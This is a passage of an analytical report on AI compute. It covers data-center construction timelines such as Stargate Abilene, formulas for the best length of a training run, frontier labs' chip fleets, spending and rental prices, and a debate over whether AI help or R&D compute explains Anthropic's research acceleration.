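Factory-built modules could shorten construction. According to the investment newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*, Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, makes units the size of a shipping container with power equipment, cooling and GPU racks already installed, and can deploy them in as little as three months. Each uses about 1 MW, so a site like Abilene would need more than 800, and it would still need a source of electricity.

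The IEA returned to these shortages in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reported that the agency had counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 GW, and described power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. The IEA's own list is broader and, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), includes delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Kauf had named much the same bottlenecks in June.

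More money has done little to relieve these shortages in the short term. The IEA expected the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026, yet it kept its central forecast for data center electricity use in 2030 close to the previous year's. It cited bottlenecks throughout the supply chain as a reason to expect slower growth before 2030.

### Stargate Abilene from bare land to a million H100-equivalents

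Abilene's construction shows how these stages fit together. The table combines Epoch AI's capacity estimates with construction dates from Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* and June article.

| Date | Event | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Crusoe begins clearing land | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024 | Work starts on the structures of Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2024 | Crusoe finishes the first building's shell, orders 10 gas turbines and clears land for the power plant | 0 | 0 |
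| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks of chips; Crusoe orders 19 more turbines | 0 | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 in operation | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 in operation | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| January 2026 | Crusoe finishes the 360 MW gas plant | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 in operation | 618 MW | 764,000 |
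| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing, and the whole site took 29. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of work on the first two buildings to their opening, the fastest it has measured. It helped that a 200 MW substation from 2022 could power both. The gas plant took 13 months to build and was ready only after both buildings were running.

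Later buildings fell behind schedule. Crusoe's building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for Buildings 3 and 4. The buildings looked finished from above that month, but Oracle indicated on 22 April that only 200 MW was operating. Epoch AI then moved its date for these buildings to late May and its date for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November (*Changelog*, 2026). Even the May date may be too early, since Cleanview wrote in June, citing a Crusoe press release, that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online.

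The September figure has the strongest support, because Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. On that reading, the jump in its database on 28 October was a late update about hardware already in place for weeks. The November figure is an extrapolation. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 then took roughly seven more months. Public evidence firmly supports about 764,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene, and the remaining quarter is probable but unconfirmed.

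On-site power also made Abilene expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but apparently not the chips. A typical finished building without chips costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. New Carlisle, which Amazon began building for Anthropic at around the same time, relied on the grid and had five times Abilene's capacity by March 2026. Cleanview concludes that the grid delivered a gigawatt sooner than on-site turbines did. Two sites are too few to establish a general rule, especially since developers can use the grid only where it has spare power.

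### Projected and actual dates for one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. Most of its current site figures give IT power instead, so the table converts IT power at the end of November 2026 to facility power using Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the operator.

| Site | Projected date for 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power, November 2026 | Estimated date of reaching 1 GW |
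|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.76 GW | Not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81 GW | Not reached |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | November 2026 |

Three sites reached 1 GW two to four months later than projected. Cleanview also used its own analysis of satellite images to date New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March. The projections would look much worse if compared with IT power. Colossus 2's IT power did not pass 1 GW until November, and Abilene's will not reach 1 GW under current plans.

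The other two results are less clear. Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case from the start. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had wrongly counted several buildings as part of the Prometheus AI site. Removing them cut the site's planned computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, so the projection and the later estimate cover different buildings. Epoch AI's power estimates can also be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and an underestimate of that size would put either site above 1 GW.

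Completion dates further in the future have moved in both directions. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin in September 2027, but a year later it expected the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI once reported an expected completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, but now projects 2028.

A delay of a few months matters because the record for computing capacity at one site has risen about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.5-fold every four months. If a site opens four months late, its capacity relative to the record at the time is therefore about two thirds of what it would have been on schedule.

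### How far ahead labs must commit

The largest possible run in a given year depends mostly on steps taken one to three years earlier. A run across all of Abilene in late 2026 would depend on land that Crusoe cleared in mid-2024 and turbines it ordered in December 2024 and June 2025. If OpenAI had decided in January 2026 that it needed a site twice as large by November, it would almost certainly have been too late. Crusoe's fastest buildings took 12 months from the start of structural work, even with the land already cleared and a substation in place.

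Labs can choose their chips after they choose a site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the growth in computing capacity comes from computing per megawatt, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year. A lab can get some of that gain by installing newer chips than it first planned, if the building's power and cooling systems suit them.

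Long lead times do not necessarily slow growth. If a company starts a larger site every year and each takes three years to build, it still opens a larger site every year. Epoch AI expected a slowdown because it thought investors would wait to see how each expansion performed before paying for the next. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing power would add about a year to the lead time.

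So far, investors have been willing to commit money before seeing the results. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and by July 2026 Air Street Press counted 26 GW in OpenAI's disclosed contracts. The slowdown has also not yet appeared in OpenAI's computing capacity, which grew about fourfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a loss of confidence among investors could still delay many of the contracted sites.

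### Renting a finished site

Anthropic avoided the wait in May 2026 by agreeing to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its spending on computing was reportedly set to double between the first and second quarters, which suggests it could use much of the new capacity almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone increased that total by up to 30%.

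The deal did less to increase the size of Anthropic's largest possible run. New Carlisle already had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, and if Anthropic could use even half of them as one training system, that system was larger than Colossus 1. The deal also didn't add to the industry's total capacity, because it transferred chips that xAI had installed in 2024 and 2025. SpaceXAI could spare them partly because it was already building Colossus 2.

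A lab looking for a similar deal would have had few options. Besides Colossus 1, Epoch AI's June data include seven operating sites with at least 300,000 H100-equivalents, all of which already served a frontier lab or its parent company. The five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but much of the rest is in smaller sites. A lab could move other work to rented capacity at those sites and free its largest site for training, but this would not make its largest site larger.

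Taking over an unfinished site saves much less time. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the capacity. Epoch AI expects the first 740,000 H100-equivalents there in September 2027, about 18 months after OpenAI withdrew.

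## How long a training run should last

A lab with 50,000 chips can in principle perform as many operations as a rival with 100,000 by training for 200 days instead of 100. To finish on the same day, however, it has to start 100 days earlier, with older methods. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold each year, the rival could train an equally capable model with 61% of the operations. A lab with a tenth of the rival's chips would need 1,000 days, and its methods would need about 80 times as much computation as the rival's to reach the same ability.

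### The best length under steady progress

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date, and that the lab keeps the chips and methods it starts with. Usable capacity, which combines the two, grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts T years before the deadline has exp(−gT) times the capacity that a run starting at the deadline would have, and it uses that capacity for T years:

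useful computation ∝ T × exp(−gT)

The slope of this curve is (1 − gT) × exp(−gT), which is zero at T = 1/g. Starting a day earlier adds a day of training but lowers the capacity on every day of the run. Once the run is longer than 1/g, the lower capacity reduces total compute by more than the extra day adds.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, g is ln 6, or 1.79, and the best length for a run is 0.56 years, or 6.7 months. If waiting a year also gives the lab a training system 3.3 times as powerful, in line with the growth of the largest site, g rises to 2.99 and the best length falls to 4.0 months.

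The table compares the 2022 answers with the same calculations using current growth rates. It assumes that computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, a figure from Epoch AI.

| What improves while the lab waits | 2022 answer | Current answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Computing per dollar and methods | 1.2 years | 5.7 months |
| Computing per dollar and budgets | 9.1 months | 10.1 months |
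| All three | 6.5 months | 4.0 months |
| All three, with new chips joining the run | 10.2 months | 4.8 months |

Most of the change comes from the estimate of how quickly methods improve. Sevilla and colleagues used a figure from research on image recognition, a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They called this the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that the true rate was higher.

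The peak of the curve is broad. A run half as long as the best length still delivers 82% of the maximum, and one twice as long delivers 74%. At a sixfold yearly gain, extending a run from 100 days to the best length, 6.7 months, doubles the number of operations but raises useful computation by only 22%. Longer training therefore does little to make up for having fewer chips. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips could go from 10% of the rival's useful computation to 12% by choosing the best length.

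### How fast training methods improve

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models, and related the score to training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

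The estimate is very uncertain because the three generations gave different values of k. The first two imply yearly gains of five- and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result that Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. Across all three, the gain could be anywhere from one (no improvement) to fifty. Tracking the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, gives ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold. This table shows the best run length if only methods improve:

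| Yearly efficiency gain | Best length |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 6.7 months |
| 9-fold | 5.5 months |
| 50-fold | 3.1 months |

Some critics doubt that efficiency has grown exponentially. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a self-described quick post by a non-expert, cites nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 at 1/600 of the training cost. That cost fell about 2.5-fold a year over the roughly seven years since GPT-2, partly because hardware became cheaper.

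The rate may also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test whether it varies. If Davidson is right, a lab with few chips loses less by starting early than the formula suggests, and a frontier lab loses more.

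### Recorded run lengths

Labs rarely disclose how long their training runs last. The table lists some known or estimated durations and the share of the maximum useful computation that a run of each length would deliver at current growth rates. The GPT-4 figure comes from Lee and the GPT-4.5 range from Epoch AI. The other two come from *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* and a comment on it by Sevilla.

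| Run | Length | Share of maximum if 6.7 months is best | Share of maximum if 4.0 months is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of 95 runs in a 2023 analysis | 180 days | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 90–100 days | 77–82% | 96–98% |
| Llama 3 | up to 90 days | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-4.5 | 90–165 days | 77–98% | 95–100% |

All of these lengths would deliver at least three quarters of the maximum. They are consistent with the model, but because the peak is so broad, they would also be consistent with many other models.

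The 2023 analysis tested whether developers weigh run length against better hardware, and found little sign of it. The runs used GPUs that were 2.5 years old on average, which roughly halved the computing they got per dollar. The model predicts that longer runs would use worse chips, but they did so only in 2016, a year with only four data points. Members of the open research group EleutherAI said that researchers could not plan around hardware and software progress because it was too hard to predict. Most of these runs were far smaller than today's frontier runs, so the results may not apply to labs that plan billion-dollar sites years ahead.

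The hardware trade-off may also be weak because new chips and buildings arrive in steps. New chips appear every one or two years, so delaying a run by a month or two usually gives a lab no better hardware. Between these steps, a lab that waits gains only better methods, so the 6.7-month figure is more relevant than the 4.0-month one.

In a 2025 update, Epoch AI found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year among 38 frontier language models released after 2020. Assuming a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it estimated the useful limit on a run's length at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and expected runs to reach it around May 2027. With a sixfold gain, the limit drops to 5.7 months, and the same trend would have reached it in about March 2026. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer,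 labs will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

### Changing a run while it is under way

The formula assumes that a lab keeps the same chips and methods throughout a run, though neither assumption is strictly true. Epoch AI thinks that labs can add new chips during a run, with some engineering effort, which gives them less reason to wait for a larger system before starting. In a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, adding chips this way raised the 2022 answer from 6.5 to 10.2 months. With current figures, it raises the answer only from 4.0 to 4.8 months, because methods now improve so fast that starting with old ones is the main drawback of a long run.

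Labs can change some methods partway as well. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's team kept improving the training methods and computer systems during the model's training run. According to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion among OpenAI staff, some of these changes noticeably improved performance. A reader of *The longest training run* had objected on the forum LessWrong that developers can resume a saved run with better learning methods. If a lab could adopt every improvement this way, it would have only cheaper chips to wait for, and the best length for a run would return to more than three years. But some improvements require a different model design, such as a new arrangement of layers or experts, and are hard to apply to a partly trained model.

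Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to say when a run ends, because a lab can pretrain a base model once and then keep improving it with new post-training methods. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 11 months after GPT-4o, but their pretraining losses were almost the same, at about 0.902 and 0.904. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These results show that ability can rise substantially with little change in pretraining, though similar losses do not prove that the models shared a base. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

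The sixfold estimate overstates how much a lab loses by starting pretraining early, because it includes gains from post-training that an older base model can still receive. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' ability scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

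*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then. A base model from 2025 would now be at a much greater disadvantage. Because the figures come from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, and both larger runs and better methods can lower the loss, they do not give a new rate of efficiency gains.

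Some labs may also continue pretraining existing models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, inferred from the published losses that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably do this. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training rather than a model pretrained from scratch. If so, the model's total training time could exceed the limit even though each stage was short, and an outsider could not tell from release dates when the run began.

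### Release pressure and late faults

Labs also do not work to a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues answer that this matters little when many labs start runs at different times, because the lab with the most training compute in any quarter will be one whose run was close to the best length. The same point holds for a lab deciding whether to continue a run. After 6.7 months, another month adds about 15% to the run's computation. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, newly started runs become about 16% more efficient in that month, so the existing run no longer grows faster than new runs improve.

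Commercial pressure can end a run well before that. Commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, Sevilla wrote that, as he understands it, developers mostly weigh improvement during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. Improvement slows as the run goes on. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, extending a run from three months to six lowers the loss by only about 3%. Post-training has to fit into the schedule too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI would have run short of time and of compute for experiments if it had tried to scale up post-training on a base model pretrained as heavily as GPT-4.5.

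A longer run also puts more work at risk. Saving the model often limits the damage from a crash, but a mistake in the data or the software can go unnoticed for weeks. ZenML describes a bug in PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, that caused rare errors throughout the GPT-4.5 run. A bug like this may do little harm, but a more serious one could force a lab to go back to a much older copy of the model or start again.

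The risk of a fault that ruins the run has the same effect in the formula as faster progress. If such faults occur at a rate of r per year, the chance of avoiding one for T years is exp(−rT), and the best length becomes 1/(g + r) years. A 5% chance of such a fault each month would cut the best length from 6.7 months to 5.0. The 5% is only an illustration, since labs do not publish how often they abandon large runs.

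## What labs spend on computing, and what a large run displaces

Chips used for a training run cannot serve customers or test new methods until the run ends. The lab's loss depends on how many chips it has, what else it could do with them and what it would pay for more.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its total capacity than any other frontier lab. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity therefore rose 17-fold in two years while power rose less than tenfold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

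Spending has grown almost as fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. He estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year. The other figures in the table come from press reports and company statements collected by Epoch AI.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
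|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | About $50 billion planned | About $3 billion, $6 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters |

Anthropic spent about $19 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times what it spent in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures are cloud bills and the latest also includes infrastructure.

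Neither lab pays for most of its hardware up front. Cloud companies and outside investors buy the chips, and the lab commits to years of payments. In an analysis of Anthropic's deals for Google's TPUs, Epoch AI found that institutional investors seem willing to lend against these commitments if suppliers such as Google and Broadcom take on part of the risk. It concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast labs' computing grows.

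### Five labs' fleets

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover computing for both research and customers. The last column shows each fleet's share of all the AI chips then operating in the world, based on Epoch's main estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Share of world, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
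| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

The OpenAI estimate is among the firmest. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power and that its chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million, within 6% of the first estimate. For the end of 2024 the two methods differ more, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

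The figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a weaker source, an internal OpenAI memo for investors that put it at 1.4 GW. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year, and the Amazon and Google chips it rents are probably cheaper than Nvidia's.

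It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's computing goes to their AI labs. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, but some of that half runs Gemini models that DeepMind built. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's share of the total is between 32% and 67%, so DeepMind may have had more computing than OpenAI, or much less. Meta also uses computing for large models that choose posts and advertisements, and its lab's share could be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

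Together the five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world total of 16 million. That total assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the labs' share rises to about 47%. This share allows for lower Google and Meta figures, which Epoch derives from chip purchases and which would also shrink with a longer delay. OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share because their computing grew faster than the world's stock of AI computing, which tripled in 2025.

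A lab with a larger fleet of chips does not necessarily have a larger training system. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, almost 40% of its fleet. OpenAI had 255,000 at Abilene, about 15% of its fleet, and the 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta were partly for Microsoft. Anthropic could therefore have had the larger training system, even though its whole fleet was two thirds the size of OpenAI's.

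### Research, training and customers

A lab divides its chips among experiments, final training runs, reinforcement learning, serving customers and internal uses such as writing code or generating training data. Experiments test new methods, mostly on small models, before the lab commits to a large run. Published figures usually group these uses into two categories, R&D compute and inference for customers.

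OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including $5 billion on R&D and $2 billion on inference for customers, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion on each. Inference spending quadrupled in a year, while R&D spending rose by only about 60%. A lab's GPU fleet can therefore grow much faster than the computing it has available for training.

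Final training runs use only part of a lab's R&D compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments and other research, including models that OpenAI did not release, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. At $1.95 per H100-hour, Epoch's estimate of what Anthropic paid that year, $5 billion would buy 2.6 billion H100-hours, enough for ten 100-day runs on 100,000 H100s. OpenAI could have afforded such a run, but no cluster of that size existed until xAI opened Colossus in September 2024. The small share for final runs might reflect the lack of a large enough training system or a judgement that experiments were worth more, and the spending figures are consistent with both.

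A lab with a large cluster does not necessarily use all of it for a single training run. Meta built a 100,000-H100 cluster in late 2024 for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that computing accounts for the majority of AI companies' costs. But within R&D, computing made up about 42% of OpenAI's expenses in 2025, or $8 billion of $19 billion. The rest went to staff, data and other costs.

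Alphabet, Google's parent, spent a similar amount, $16.8 billion, on an accounting category that consists mostly of shared AI research. The same money probably buys more computing at Google, which designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100-equivalent hour and guesses that DeepMind had around a million H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025, compared with about 900,000 at OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training work takes roughly 40% of all Google's computing. Epoch finds this hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to its cloud business, which would leave only 10% for consumer AI products, advertising and everything else.

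Most of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025 went to R&D. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they allocate their computing, along with how much AI contributes to research and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own measurements and said it would let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company. One reason it gave was that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a coordinated slowdown, and the company expected its figures to change if labs agreed to one.

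### The rental price of 100,000 chips for 100 days

Reserving 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 100,000 × 100 × 24 = 240 million chip-hours. The simplest way to value them is at rental market prices. The 2025 prices below come from a SemiAnalysis survey of three-year contracts, and the other two are calculated from the monthly payments to SpaceX.

| Contract | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100-equivalent hour | 240 million chip-hours |
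|---|---|---|---|
| H100, August 2025 | $1.30 | $1.30 | $0.31 billion |
| GB300, August 2025 | $3.96 | $1.57 | $0.95 billion |
| Anthropic at Colossus 1 and 2, from May 2026 | $5.27 | about $3.30 | $1.26 billion |
| Google at SpaceX, from October 2026 | $11.46 | about $4.50 | $2.75 billion |

Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Adding 30% to the GB300 survey price gives $5.15 an hour, or $1.24 billion for the run. This assumes prices changed little between August and the end of 2025. At the rate Google pays, the same run would cost more than twice as much.

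Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 237 million chip-hours, so the example run costs about one month's rent. The rent comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's computing bill for 2025. Three months' rent at the full rate equals almost two fifths of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026.

The price is high for the hardware, at roughly twice the 2025 survey price per H100-equivalent. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, where most of the chips are H100s and H200s, and an estimated 95,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, for a total of about 516,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic was paying partly for speed, since the chips were already running. The 90-day exit clause also leaves SpaceX with the risk of having to find a new tenant, a risk it would not face under a three-year contract.

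Google's deal is stronger evidence of a shortage. It has agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, presumably Blackwells, even though its own chips cost it less than a quarter as much for the same theoretical speed. It would have little reason to rent them if it could get enough of its own. Some of the rented chips may be for cloud customers who want Nvidia hardware, in which case the price is weaker evidence of what computing is worth to DeepMind.

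SpaceX has made the opposite choice, renting about 45% of the capacity at the two Colossus sites to Anthropic and Google. That figure uses Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 and assumes that Google's chips are there. Reflection rents a small additional amount for $150 million a month, which would pay for about 18,000 chips at Google's price or twice as many at Anthropic's average price. The three deals bring in $2.3 billion a month. SpaceX evidently values that income more than the larger training runs its own lab could do with the chips.

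### Customer revenue forgone

A lab that serves customers with its chips may earn more than their rental price. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). If half of its $50 billion computing budget for 2026 goes to serving customers, each dollar spent on them brings in about $1.60. The 2025 figures give the same ratio. At that rate, chips worth $1.24 billion would bring in about $2.0 billion over the 100 days.

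Anthropic seems to earn more from its computing than OpenAI does. Its annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May 2026, when it was spending about $24 billion a year on computing. If half of that spending went to serving customers, each dollar of it brought in $3.75, and at that rate the same chips would earn about $4.6 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because Anthropic counts all the revenue from Claude models sold through cloud companies, while OpenAI counted only its share of comparable sales until 2026.

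These are averages, and the next 100,000 chips could earn much less if the lab already had enough for its customers. In 2026 it probably did not. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and that the industry was still not buying enough computing to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described an analysis from the same spring in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Much of OpenAI's computing also goes to free ChatGPT users, so chips assigned only to paying customers would earn more than the average.

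Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however busy the chips are, so a lab short of capacity can tighten usage limits or slow down answers and lose little revenue, unless customers later leave for a competitor.

A lab that reserves its own chips for a training run can limit the lost revenue by renting others to serve its customers. If it can rent 100,000 similar chips at the market price, reserving its own chips costs it no more than that rent, even if customers would have paid more for the service those chips provided. Few sites have that many chips to spare at short notice, but the lab can rent them across many sites because copies of a model serving customers run independently.

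### Chips that wait for a run to start

A large run needs all its chips at once, but they rarely become available at the same time. Leaving 100,000 GB300s idle for a day wastes 2.4 million chip-hours, worth about $12 million at $5.15 per chip-hour. If the chips become available at a steady rate over 30 days and the lab holds each one until the last is ready, the average chip sits idle for 15 days. The lab loses 36 million chip-hours, which adds 15% to the cost of the 100-day run.

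The wait can be far longer at a new site. According to Epoch AI, Abilene's eight buildings opened between September 2025 and November 2026. If OpenAI had left each one idle until the last was ready, the site would have lost 1,141 building-days of computing, more than the 800 that a 100-day run across all eight buildings uses.

In practice a lab would use the early buildings to serve customers or run experiments that last hours or days, then clear the chips when the large run is ready. By waiting, the lab loses only the difference in value between this interim work and the best use of the chips. The loss grows if customers come to depend on the capacity, because the lab then has to take it away from them to start the run.

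### How much experiments are worth

Whether a lab should reserve chips for one large run depends on how much it would learn by using them for experiments instead. There is little public evidence on this, and the most detailed comes from a dispute over why Anthropic's research has sped up.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

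The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other labs' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

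Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Ruling out training compute leaves open the possibility that Anthropic sped up by running more experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain in labour means AI is as useful to a lab as having every employee work at four times the speed. With the same chips, the formula gives only 2.1 times as much progress, because many of the extra ideas would have to wait for testing. An earlier guess from METR (2026), made in July 2026, was that Anthropic's overall research would double in speed when researchers became about 3.5 times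 as productive. The formula gives about the same result, since 3.5^0.55 is 2.0.

Tadepalli then asks how much computing a lab would choose to use. Under the formula, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If AI doubles the lab's labour, the next chip becomes more useful, and the lab should keep adding chips until its computing has doubled too. Progress then doubles as well. Labour accounts for a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and computing for 2^0.45, or 1.37.

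On this reasoning, AI accounts for 55% of any joint gain and R&D compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%. That attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the lab the same as the last. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since a lab must either buy the extra computing or take it from training and customers. If the cost of the next chip rises as the lab uses more, the lab will add fewer, and AI's share of the credit goes up. Solving the formula for different rates of increase gives these shares:

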